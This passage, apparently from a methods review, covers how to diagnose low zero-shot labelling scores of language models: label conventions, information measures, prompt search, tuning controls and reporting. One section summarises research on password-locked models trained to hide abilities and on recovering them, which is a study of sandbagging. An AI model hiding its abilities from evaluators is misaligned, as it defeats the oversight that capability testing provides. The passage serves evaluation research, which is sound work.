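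Where all annotators agreed, the tuned model's divergence was 0.10, compared with 0.31 to 0.56 for the prompted models. Its largest advantage was not on the ambiguous texts. It also tracked human uncertainty better. The spread of its probabilities had a correlation of 0.47 with the spread of people's labels, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the prompted models. The comparison may favour the tuned model, RoBERTa, because the researchers say they drew the texts from the whole corpus and do not mention excluding the model's training data. The prompted models were also small ones, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Still, the results do not support the idea that prompted models score lower only because single labels hide human disagreement.

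In research on speech, *VoxEmo* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It claims that zero-shot speech models trail trained systems on single labels but "uniquely align with human subjective distributions". The single-label claim is well supported, since both models tested scored below the trained baseline on all 30 datasets where a comparison was possible. The claim about distributions is not, because those tests include no trained system and no deliberate chance baseline.

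One prompt had Qwen2-Audio describe the sound of the voice first, and the model's output was unreadable 93% of the time on average. The scorer replaced each unreadable answer with equal probabilities for all emotions, so the results for this prompt serve roughly as a chance baseline. The table shows the divergence from human labels, where lower is better.

| Recordings | Mostly equal probabilities | Direct prompt | Five prompts combined |
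|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (acted) | 0.253 | 0.196 | 0.175 |
| MSP-Podcast, first test set | 0.361 | 0.421 | 0.346 |
| MSP-Podcast, second test set | 0.334 | 0.361 | 0.313 |

On the acted recordings, Qwen2-Audio's real answers were clearly closer to the human labels. On the podcasts, which contain natural speech, its direct answers did worse than mostly equal probabilities, and combining five prompts was only slightly better. A flat distribution can resemble the human labels because people disagree a lot. A model's distributions would have to beat both a flat guess and a trained system to show that the model captures this disagreement.

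### When should the dataset's label win?

The dataset's label should take precedence when the user wants to measure what its convention defines. A researcher counting peaceful protests needs to exclude window-smashing, even if most readers would call it a protest. Someone extending a series of political events needs the new labels to follow the old rules, or a change in definition will look like a change in the events themselves. Readers' preferences are irrelevant in both cases. A prompted model that was not told the rule may give a sensible reading of the text that is still the wrong label for that purpose.

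The right answer also depends on the aim when the label records something the text does not contain. MELD's annotators saw the speaker frown, so their label is right if the aim is to know what the speaker felt, and the "joy" that a reader infers from the transcript is wrong. But "joy" is the better answer if the aim is to know how the words come across in writing, and MELD is the wrong test for that.

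Some conventions don't serve the user's purpose. Philippov and colleagues, who work on a dictionary for language learners, made their own, coarser list of senses, so a model that confuses two nearly identical senses in the standard list may have done nothing wrong for their purposes. Annotators also have to be able to apply a convention. If trained coders with the full codebook and the same evidence can't reproduce a label, its presence in the dataset is not enough reason to prefer it to the model's answer.

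## How does bringing out an existing ability differ from teaching a new one?

When a few hundred labels raise a prompted model's score most of the way to a tuned model's, the prompted model may have been able to do the task all along, but the improvement alone doesn't prove it.

1. A little tuning, or a few examples in the prompt, closes most of the gap.
2. So little data could not have taught the skill.
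3. So the model already had the skill, and the data only brought it out.

A general version of this argument, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly settles the form of its answers. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, sort the evidence for it into three kinds. First, about 1,000 examples can turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions well. Second, methods such as LoRA work while training less than 1% as many parameters as the model contains. Third, a well-designed prompt is sometimes enough, without any further training.

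### Does a little data close the gap?

In labelling tasks, a little training is often enough to bring out an ability the model already has. With 500 labels per dataset, LoRA closed a median 97% of the gap between Jev and the published methods. Critics of the hypothesis that tuning mainly brings out existing abilities point to other tasks, where performance keeps rising through a great deal of training, and conclude that the hypothesis is at best incomplete.

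Closing a gap also means little if the score is easy to reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues address this by restating the hypothesis in terms of program length. They define a task's complexity at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score, counting any prompt, training data or added weights the program uses. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with access to it. In their tests, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough to adapt models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some tasks.

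The condition that the task must be hard without the model matters for labelling. On DailyDialog, a program that always prints "neutral" gets a weighted F1 of 0.73, so a model can quickly rise to that score without any ability to read emotions.

Models that had only been pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance. After general post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level. Chat models have already had that training, which partly explains why a few labels can improve them so much.

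### What can a little data teach?

The second step holds for large skills but not for small rules. Whether a project counts violent events as protests is a single yes-or-no choice, and one sentence can teach it to someone who didn't know it. Learning the rule that quickly doesn't show that the person already knew it. Much of what a prompted model lacks may be small rules like this one.

The third step therefore needs to be split. A model may already be able to tell the texts apart without knowing where these annotators drew the boundaries between labels. Labels can also raise a score while making little use of the model's abilities, as the vote among similar examples showed.

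Tuning without outside labels is a more direct test, because any improvement can't have come from information in those labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that such methods have raised accuracy on many kinds of task, but they argue that the usual test datasets make the methods look better than they are. In a post on this work, Anthropic describes adding features to mathematics problems, such as a solution's tense or punctuation, that were unrelated to whether the solution was correct. Most methods picked up the most noticeable feature, even when the prompt specified another. Evidently, labels at least show which distinction someone wants, which a model can't reliably work out for itself.

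### Counting what the labels add

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its labels. If a model gives the reference label a probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. A label at 50% costs 1 bit, and one at 12.5% costs 3. Excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n·L.

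Here pᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples, so the sum adds up the loss on each label just before the model trains on it. L is the final model's average loss per label on new texts, and n is the number of training examples.

Suppose a model trains on four texts in turn and, just before training on each, gives its label a probability of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2 respectively. Encoding the labels then takes 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, or 7 in total. If encoding new labels with the final model still takes 1 bit each, four labels take 4 bits, so the EDL is 7 − 4 = 3 bits.

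The name comes from a thought experiment in which two people have the same model, texts and training recipe, but only one has the labels. That person needs to send only the labels for the other to build the same tuned model, and the sum is the length of that message. Subtracting n·L removes the part that remains unpredictable even after training.

Random labels give an EDL of about zero. When seven equally likely labels are assigned at random, an unseen label takes log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits to encode both before and after training. Memorising the training labels over repeated passes doesn't change this, because the sum counts only the first encounter with each label and L is measured on new texts. This assumes that the model starts by giving the labels roughly equal probabilities. A model with a strong default answer would need more bits at first, and the EDL would be positive as it learned to drop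 the default.

EDL counts annotators' consistent habits in full, because learning them makes new labels from the same annotators easier to predict. It therefore separates regularities from noise, but doesn't distinguish a better reading of the texts from a better fit to the codebook. Donoway and colleagues say that EDL does not measure understanding.

If only one of 1,024 possible rules fits an example, and the model considered them all equally likely, the label gives log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information about the rule, even if there are only two possible labels. But such surprising labels are rare. On average, a two-way label can carry at most 1 bit, so Donoway and colleagues go too far when they write that a label with little uncertainty of its own can, on average, carry much more information about the rule than its uncertainty.

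### The early drop from learning the format

A model that would normally begin its answer with "The speaker sounds" gives the bare label "joy" a very low probability. If the seven valid labels together get only 1% of the probability, this adds log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits to the loss on each reference label. The extra loss disappears after a few examples, on every text at once, whether or not the model has become better at recognising joy.

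The training curve then falls steeply at first and slowly afterwards, and an evaluator could mistake the steep part for a new skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or normalising the outputs. For labelling, normalising could mean rescaling the probabilities of the listed labels to add up to 1, as a typed decision model such as Jev already does.

Beyond the format, bringing out an ability and teaching a new one should produce different curves of EDL per example against dataset size. When training brings out an ability, EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows, because most of the learning comes from the first examples. When training teaches something new, it should rise before it falls. In a simplified model with K equally common concepts, where the learner must see each concept at least once, EDL per example peaks after about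 1.8 × K examples.

A rising curve would still be hard to interpret on a labelling task. Even a model that reads the texts perfectly well could produce one, because it would need at least one example of nearly every code to learn what 49 unfamiliar code numbers stand for.

### Seven emotions under the wrong names

Suppose a model groups lines of dialogue perfectly by MELD's seven emotions but mixes up the names, for example by calling every angry line "joy" and every joyful one "fear". Its accuracy could be zero. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to assign seven names to seven groups, so identifying the correct assignment takes at most log₂ 5,040 ≈ 12.3 bits of information.

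An ideal learner needs one labelled line from each of six groups. The first label has seven possible values, the second has six left, and so on:

log₂ 7 + log₂ 6 + log₂ 5 + log₂ 4 + log₂ 3 + log₂ 2 = 12.3.

The seventh name follows by elimination. Every later label costs nothing, so the EDL is also 12.3 bits.

Suppose instead that the model can't distinguish anger from disgust and gives each a probability of 50% on such lines. Its loss is then 1 bit per line at first. If the loss falls evenly to zero over 300 of these lines, learning the distinction takes about 150 bits.

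| What has to change | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Two of the seven names are swapped, but nobody knows which two | 4.4 |
| All seven names are in an unknown order | 12.3 |
| Each class needs a bias, chosen from 32 possible values | 30 |
| The model must learn to tell two emotions apart over 300 lines | 150 |

The biases take 30 bits, not 35, because only the differences between them matter. That leaves six numbers of 5 bits each.

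The number of examples a learner needs is a poor guide to the number of bits it needs. Fear and disgust together make up 118 of MELD's 2,610 test lines, and the ideal learner needs to see at least one line with either label. In a random sample with the same proportions, that takes 22 lines on average, so a correction of 12 bits could require dozens of labels.

A prompt may not be able to make even a small correction, such as swapping "positive" and "negative", which takes a single bit of information to specify. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested prompts whose examples had swapped labels and concluded that small language models can't flip their labels. But Mistral-7B did better when Mishra and colleagues gave it relabelled examples similar to each text it had to label, so the result probably depends on the model and the choice of examples.

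### What the experiments measured

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counted trained parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of the billions in a model.

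*Bits That Count* (2026), apparently the companion to the theoretical paper on EDL, reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example recovered a large share of a model's best performance.

Donoway and colleagues preview results from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and from a model trained on simple stories. Methods such as LoRA began to fall behind full tuning once EDL reached about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when the ability already existed, but only above 1 bit per trained parameter when it was new. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

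The most convincing result comes from an experiment in which the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in another notation, and then trained it on the target task, so they knew what it had learned beforehand. The earlier training reduced the information the model needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the shape expected when teaching a new ability to the shape expected when bringing out an existing one.

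The tasks in these papers include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. An arithmetic problem has one right answer whoever marks it, so the results don't show how much of a gain on MELD would come from learning where the annotators draw the lines between labels.

The limits per parameter also don't show whether tuning taught Jev's rivals a new ability or brought out an existing one, because LoRA would have had enough room for either. Five hundred labels from seven classes carry at most about 1,400 bits, if the model starts no worse than guessing. Spread over the 131,072 parameters in the earlier example of LoRA on one matrix, that is only about 0.01 bits per parameter, and tuning usually covers many matrices.

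### Five examples in a legal benchmark

Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so a large gain from them seems to be good evidence that the model already had the ability. *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026) tested nine language models on texts from international courts and the UN Security Council. The models had to mark every reference to a legal source and assign it one of seven types, such as treaty, domestic law or "soft law" (non-binding declarations and plans). An answer counted only if both the type and the exact stretch of text were right. The table shows micro-F1 out of 100 for five of the models.

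| Model | No examples | Five examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3 | 87.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 69.8 | 75.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | 86.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6 | 81.1 | 0.5 |

An XLM-RoBERTa encoder tuned on 2,110 labelled sentences scored 84.9. With the examples, two of the Claude models went from well below that score to slightly above it. Skura and colleagues suggest that the examples corrected a "calibration failure" rather than making up for a missing ability.

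Several details support the second half of that reading. At the dataset's average of 2.7 references per sentence, five examples contain about 14 type labels, or at most 38 bits, not counting the boundaries of each reference, which is far too little to teach international law. On the development set, one example raised the average score from 76.3 to 83.6, and five raised it only to 84.6. Sonnet also moved from eighth place to second, which suggests that the test without examples was a poor measure of what the models could do.

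Opus 4.6's scores for soft law are a further clue. The model drafted the dataset's labels before a human reviewed them, and its soft law drafts matched the final labels with an F1 of 0.86. When it labelled the test sentences without examples, its F1 was only 0.18. Five examples raised this to 0.71. The reviewer worked from the drafts, which inflates the 0.86. But the model's answers must still have differed greatly between drafting and labelling without examples, even though both set-ups included the same glossary.

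If "calibration" means a fixed correction per label, it seems too narrow a word for what changed. One of the published examples shows that an EU directive counts as domestic law, not a treaty, but the glossary in the prompt already stated this rule. Sonnet's F1 rose by 30 points on domestic law and by 26 on treaties, as expected if it had been calling EU directives treaties and then stopped. The examples may have led the model to apply rules it had been given but hadn't followed.

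Other explanations remain possible. The researchers chose the examples by hand to show difficult boundaries, so part of the gain may come from the model learning where a reference begins and ends. They also cite Min and colleagues, whose result with random labels suggests that examples mainly show the format. That result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own view that the examples teach contrasts between labels. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show which account is right, but the researchers do not report doing this.

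The examples hardly helped with references to court cases. Average F1 across the nine models rose by about 3 points, to 0.58, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with the examples than without them. The models may lack an ability that these references require, or the labels may be hard for anyone to predict. About half of the final labels for court cases had no exact match in the drafts.

### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

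In most studies, researchers don't know beforehand whether the model has the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by training models to hide known abilities. The models did well on tasks such as programming and mathematics only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance by tuning the models without the password.

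A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration could recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Labels also contain little information, at most 2.8 bits for a label from a list of seven, so even a model with the full ability would probably need hundreds of them.

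The results may not carry over to ordinary labelling. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the hidden behaviour into the models shortly before, which may have left it unusually easy to recover. In a smaller experiment, models that had learned to hide the ability from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data. A password is also a simple switch, whereas a model may do badly at labelling for many reasons that differ from text to text.

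The demonstrations also had to be good. When many of them were wrong, performance ended up lower regardless of the total number, and some labelling datasets contain many wrong labels. Most importantly, these models had already learned the behaviour that the demonstrations showed, whereas a model that has never seen a project's private coding rules has no such behaviour to recover.

### What success and failure show

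Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability as the model's own if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the ability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. In labelling, a codebook tells the model what the task is. A prompt that includes a line nearly identical to the one being labelled, along with its label, as happened on IEMOCAP, comes closer to supplying the ability, as the dictionary does.

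If a model passes a fair test, it has the ability, provided that guessing, a constant answer or copying could not have produced the score. Failure under one prompt doesn't show that the ability is absent, because another prompt might have worked. A model may have the ability even if many prompts fail. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) also used models with hidden abilities, and on one programming task, only tuning recovered the ability.

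A failed prompt is still some evidence that the model lacks the ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and that a given prompt would reveal the ability 60% of the time if the model has it. One failure lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 50% to 29% (0.2/0.7). Three failures lower it to 6%, but only if the prompts fail for unrelated reasons. If all three prompts leave out the same annotation rule, the second and third failures add almost no evidence.

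## How can an evaluator find the cause of a low score?

An evaluator learns more by changing a different part of the test each time, such as the parser, the codebook or the label names, than by trying more prompts of the same kind. The nine steps below each test a different explanation and are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Step | Cause it tests | Data it needs | What counts against that cause |
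|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the raw answers and count invalid labels | Format errors, cut-off output, refusals | No labels | Nearly every answer is complete and on the list |
| 2. Compare how often the model and the annotators use each label | A default answer, or a wider or narrower idea of a category | Label counts for the test set | The shares match |
| 3. Put the annotators' codebook in the prompt | Missing rules | The codebook and some labelled texts | The score stays the same, and the model can follow a codebook |
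| 4. Rename the labels A, B, C | Names that override definitions | None to detect an effect, some to see if it helps | Renaming changes no more answers than repeating the request |
| 5. Fit a correction for each label | A default answer | About 100 labelled texts | The score on other texts hardly moves |
| 6. Add labelled examples | Rules that nobody wrote down | A few labelled texts, or a training set to search | Examples with shuffled labels help just as much |
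| 7. Search for a better prompt | Poor wording | Labels for the search and others for choosing the winner | Many varied prompts reach the same score |
| 8. Tune the model on a few hundred labels | An ability that no prompt has brought out | A few hundred labelled texts | A small model or a vote among similar texts does as well |
| 9. Have experts review the disagreements | Wrong or debatable reference labels | A sample of texts and at least two experts | Experts who know the annotators' rules choose the reference label |

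### Why some labels must stay out of the prompt

Several of these steps use labelled texts, and the evaluator needs different texts to measure the final score. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on 200 texts, and each prompt would be right 70% of the time in the long run. Chance typically moves each score by about 3 points, so the best of the 20 would score about 76% on average if their errors were independent. Prompts for one model tend to fail on the same texts, which makes the inflation in the best score smaller, but it still favours whichever side tried more versions.

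Test labels can also enter a prompt more directly, when someone reads the model's mistakes on the test set and writes a rule that fixes them. The prompt then contains information about those labels, much as a model's weights would if it were tuned on them.

McLaren and colleagues recommend splitting the labelled data into three parts. The evaluator takes examples for the prompt from the training part, compares prompts on the validation part, and runs the best prompt once on the test part. Two parts are enough if the evaluator gives the model the annotators' own codebook and never revises it. It makes sense to split dialogues by conversation, so that lines from the same conversation don't end up in different parts.

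METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, similarly advises evaluators of AI agents to improve the set-up on development tasks before running the test tasks. If the score is much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluators may have overfitted. METR calls its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them. It suggests in the accompanying protocol that the guidelines could help with any evaluation that depends on what a model can do.

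### What can the answers show before anything changes?

*Less Is More* (2026) reports that one of Google's Gemma models scored either 50% or 85% on true-or-false reasoning questions, depending on the provider's limit on output length. A score of 50% would look like guessing, but an evaluator who read the raw answers would see that many stop before reaching a verdict.

METR distinguishes spurious failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if it recurs, mostly goes in one direction, and is something an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct. Evaluators may fix spurious failures even during the final test, but they may work on real ones, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, only with the development tasks. If the instructions are ambiguous and a model gets a low score for a reasonable reading of them, METR counts that as a fault in the task. By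 that standard, a low score caused by an unstated annotation convention is also a fault in the task.

The same model can fail for different reasons on different datasets. Halterman and Keith read samples of Mistral-7B's answers and sorted them by hand. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, half of the 24 answers were mistakes of meaning or reasoning, and none broke the output rules. On party manifestos, where 45% broke the rules, only 29% were mistakes of meaning or reasoning. The reference label was wrong in 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the dataset.

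The label counts in step 2 set a minimum on the number of errors. If a model gives label i to aᵢ of N texts and the annotators gave it to nᵢ, then

error rate ≥ Σ max(0, aᵢ − nᵢ) / N.

If a model uses a label more times than it appears in the correct answers, the surplus uses must be mistakes. If a model is wrong on 40% of texts but its surplus is only 10% of texts, most of its errors cancel out in the label counts, so a habit of falling back on a default answer is unlikely to explain all of them.

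### Can the model follow a codebook at all?

Adding the codebook to the prompt can show whether missing rules caused the low score, but only if the model can use a codebook. Halterman and Keith devised seven tests of whether a model can do so, four of which need no labelled data.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels | Checks that each answer contains a label from the codebook | No |
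| Definition recall | Copies a definition from the codebook and asks which label it belongs to | No |
| Example recall | Does the same with the codebook's own examples | No |
| Order | Reverses or shuffles the categories and compares the answers | No |
| Exclusion rule | Adds a mention of elephants to the text, a rule about elephants to the codebook, both or neither | Yes |
| Neutral names | Replaces the label names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Yes |
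| Swapped names | Attaches each name to another label's definition | Yes |

The exclusion test uses the elephant rule described earlier. A model passes only if it gets all four combinations right, and a model that ignores the codebook fails where the rule applies.

Halterman and Keith ran the four label-free tests on four open models. OLMo-7B did so badly that they dropped it before the later stages. The other three did well on the tests of valid labels and recall, but all four changed some answers when the order of the categories changed. The two models they tested further did poorly on the exclusion test and scored lower when the category names were neutral or swapped.

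These tests are better at ruling a model out than at showing it is good enough. A model can pass the recall tests just by matching identical text, and a model that answered "riot" to everything would get perfect scores on the valid-label and order tests.

The codebook's layout also affects the score. Mistral-7B labelled US protests with a weighted F1 of 0.51 using the original codebook and 0.65 after Halterman and Keith rearranged it into labels, definitions, clarifications and, where available, examples. An evaluator who pasted the original into the prompt and saw little improvement could wrongly conclude that its rules didn't matter.

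An evaluator who adds a definition to a prompt should count both the answers it corrects and the answers it turns wrong, because the two can cancel out in the total score. Casanova and colleagues report a rescue rate, the share of wrong answers that a new prompt corrects, and a corruption rate, the share of correct answers that it turns wrong. In one test, they gave Mistral-Small-24B a definition of hate speech from a Twitter dataset to use on other datasets. The definition rescued 73.7% of the model's errors but corrupted 21.0% of its correct answers. The model had been right about 78% of the time, so roughly 16% of all answers changed in each direction and accuracy barely moved.

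For step 4, the evaluator can use the two-call renaming test described earlier.

### How far should the search for a better prompt go?

Labelled examples can reveal an ability that instructions alone do not, but they can also lower scores. In one of McLaren and colleagues' tasks, models judged how distant parliamentary speeches made climate change seem, and adding examples raised DeepSeek R1's F1 from about 0.39 to 0.68. But averaged over four tasks, examples lowered scores by 0.03 to 0.04 for the two models that had done best without them. A drop after adding examples is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability.

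Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much prompts affect scores on HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks that typically tests every model with one fixed prompt. They tried five prompting methods on six models and seven benchmarks. With each model's best method, the average score rose by about 6 points, and the ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On medical calculations, for example, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% with the standard prompt, but with each model's best method, o3 Mini scored 34.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.3%.

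Most of the gain came from asking the models to reason step by step. The average score was 60.5% with the standard prompt, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% across the two automatic prompt optimizers. The optimizers used training and validation data separate from the test questions. Choosing each model's best method by its test score slightly inflates the 6-point gain, but step-by-step reasoning alone raised the average by 5.7 points.

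These benchmarks mostly test reasoning and medical knowledge, so the gains may not carry over to labelling. The closest to a labelling task is Medec, where models look for errors in clinical notes. Even the best method changed the scores of four of the six models by less than 2 points on Medec. In McLaren and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek R1's score from 0.71 to 0.47 on a two-way judgement of economic sentiment. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore worth testing on a validation set before relying on it.

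A search for better prompts can also stall. In *Less Is More*, one model stayed at about 71% to 79% across more than 45 prompts, and merging two complementary prompts gave roughly the average of their scores. Such a plateau suggests that wording is no longer the main obstacle, at least for prompts of that kind. A search that lowers the score is much weaker evidence of this. For example, Casanova and colleagues found that automatically chosen examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B from 76.7% to 72.3%.

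In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks its researchers to run a baseline and a pilot study, then fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. The aim is to find the most a model can do, so that a dangerous ability doesn't go unnoticed. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model labels texts for an ordinary user may care more about its score with the first sensible prompt.

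### What do tuning and expert review add?

An evaluator needs controls before treating a gain from tuning as evidence of the model's own ability. In an invented example, tuning on 300 labels raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and the evaluator runs three less demanding comparisons on the same data.

| Control | Accuracy | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, tuned on shuffled labels | 64% | Learning the output format and how common each label is |
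| A vote among the most similar training texts | 70% | Copying labels from similar texts |
| A small encoder, tuned on the same labels | 68% | What the labels can teach a model with much less prior knowledge |

The tuned model scores 5 points higher than the best control, and that part of the gain is the hardest to explain by anything other than the larger model's knowledge. If a control had also reached 75%, the gain would no longer be evidence that the larger model has the ability, though it might still have it.

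For the expert review, the evaluator shows experts each disputed text with both labels in random order, without revealing which came from the model. Only some of the experts should see the annotators' rules and evidence, so that unstated conventions show up. The sample should also include texts on which the model and the reference label agree, to catch mistakes they share. With 100 disputed texts, the share on which experts prefer the model's label has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

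METR suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which has been trained to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure misses that ability, then its failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

### Two worked cases

These steps can lead to very different results, as they do on two of the test sets from Šuppa and Kopčan. In EZ-STANCE A, a model decides whether a tweet's author is for, against or neutral towards a target. In INLI, it decides whether a sentence follows explicitly from a short text, follows only by implication, contradicts the text or is unrelated to it. For example, if someone asks whether a woman eats a lot and the answer is "She eats like a bird", the sentence "She eats a small amount" follows by implication.

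| System | EZ-STANCE A | INLI |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, original question | 60.7 | 77.0 |
| Jev, original question with fitted biases | 62.0 | 78.0 |
| Jev, best rewritten question | 68.6 | 77.3 |
| Jev, optimized questions with a regression | 77.0 | 81.8 |
| Fine-tuned encoder, same labels | 69.8 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA, same labels | 79.5 | 85.9 |
| Published method, full training set | 81.2 | 92.4 |

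On EZ-STANCE A, the optimized questions close (77.0 − 60.7)/(81.2 − 60.7), or about 80%, of the gap without changing Jev's weights. Fitted biases do little, so a default answer was not the main cause of the low original score. A question that a language model rewrote from the task definition alone adds 8 points without a regression on Jev's answers, so at least 8 points of the shortfall came from a failure to elicit the ability.

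The encoder, which acts as a control, reaches only 69.8 with the same labels. The labels alone therefore don't easily produce a score of 77, and Jev's ability to read the tweets must have contributed a good deal. An evaluator could fairly conclude that the original score understated how well Jev can judge stance.

It is less clear what the original question lacked. Šuppa and Kopčan ran the search three times, and each resulting question stated some of the dataset's conventions. Deleting those sentences lowered the scores by 9.1, 4.5 and 1.0 points, although the complete questions all scored between 75.8 and 77.7. Different questions can evidently reach about the same score, so a high score doesn't identify one missing rule. Some optimized questions in the study also gave Jev labelled examples similar to each text. If these three did, a vote among those examples' labels might account for part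 of the gain.

On INLI, the same search raises the score only from 77.0 to 81.8, about 31% of the gap to 92.4. Rewriting the question adds 0.3 points and fitting biases adds about 1, so neither the wording nor a bias toward a default answer seems to be the main problem, though the search may have missed better wordings.

This time the encoder beats Jev by 4 points, so the labels evidently contain some pattern that Jev's answers to these questions don't capture. Jev may lack a skill, such as recognising what a remark implies, or the pattern may come from where INLI's annotators drew the line between explicit and implied. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute the shortfall, with medium confidence, to an unstated convention. However, none of the three sets of questions found for INLI includes a convention missing from the original, which counts somewhat against their explanation unless the search was unable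 to find wording for the convention.

Jev is more often wrong on INLI items where it is less confident. When Šuppa and Kopčan left out its least confident answers, its accuracy on the rest usually reached the published figure. Both explanations predict this, since an unfamiliar boundary and a difficult inference would each lower a model's confidence.

Nobody outside TypeSafe can tune Jev, so outside evaluators can't use step 8 on it. Tuning raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 76.4 with Jev's optimized questions to 85.9 with LoRA, but LoRA could have taught it either the skill or the boundary. A blind review of Jev's errors by people who know INLI's guidelines would be the best way to decide. Even the tuned models score 6.5 points below the published method, which had the full training set, so part of the gap may come from having fewer labels.

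The 80% and the 31% may both be a little high, because Šuppa and Kopčan developed their search on these two datasets, among others.

### Why the order of the steps matters

How much a change seems to contribute depends on which other changes the evaluator has already made. Šuppa and Kopčan tested two changes separately and together on the hate-speech dataset HateXplain.

| HateXplain, macro-F1 | Original question | With convention sentences |
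|---|---|---|
| No fitted biases | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Fitted biases | 59.4 | 63.5 |

The two changes together add 7.7 points. If the evaluator states the conventions first, they seem to contribute 1.1 points and the biases 6.6. If the evaluator adds the biases first, they seem to contribute 3.6 points and the conventions 4.1. The conventions therefore account for 14% or 53% of the gain, depending on the order, although the final system is the same. Stating a rule may have moved Jev's probabilities in the right direction but changed few answers until the biases moved the cutoffs.

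Two steps can also correct the same errors, as may happen with a codebook that says when to answer "neutral" and a fitted bias that makes "neutral" less likely. The evaluator would then attribute the shared improvement to whichever step came first.

One remedy is to average each change's effect over both orders, which here gives 2.6 points to the conventions and 5.1 to the biases. Testing every combination takes four runs for two changes but 512 for nine, so this method is practical only for the few changes that matter most. In any case, an evaluator should fix format errors first, since an unreadable answer hides the effect of every other change.

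McLaren and colleagues suggest a different order for researchers who are still choosing a model. They would compare models first, then test examples, and try other prompt styles only if the result is still unsatisfactory. In their tests, the choice of model could change F1 by more than 0.15, while prompt style had erratic effects.

### Why both sides need the same effort

Developers of a tuned system usually try several settings and keep the best. If they compare it with a model given only one prompt, the result partly reflects the difference in effort. When Aali and colleagues changed only the prompting method, the ranking of the models changed. Šuppa and Kopčan optimized Jev's questions because the papers they compared it with had tuned their own methods.

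Equal effort means at least the same labels, the same validation set and a similar number of attempts. The last condition is hard to meet. The search for Jev generated 80 new questions per run, while LoRA tuning produced only six versions of the model to choose from, one for each combination of two learning rates and three rounds of training. LoRA often did best in its last round, so more training might have improved it further. It still scored higher overall, and its lead is more convincing because it had fewer attempts.

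### What should a report of a zero-shot score state?

McLaren and colleagues ask researchers to report the model and its exact version, any compression of its weights, the full prompt, the sampling settings, whether the prompt contained examples and how they chose them, the hardware, and the time and energy used. For a labelling task, readers also need to know:

- how the software extracted a label from each answer, how many answers were invalid and how it scored them
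- how often the model and the annotators used each label, with the score for each class and the score of a constant answer
- which version of the codebook the annotators had, how much of it was in the prompt, and what evidence they had that the model lacked, such as video
- how many prompts the researchers tried, on which labels, and how widely the scores varied
- how many labels and attempts went into any tuned system in the comparison

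AISI also has its researchers report the techniques that didn't work, which saves others from repeating them. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It suggests testing that declaration afterwards by having another team try to improve the performance.
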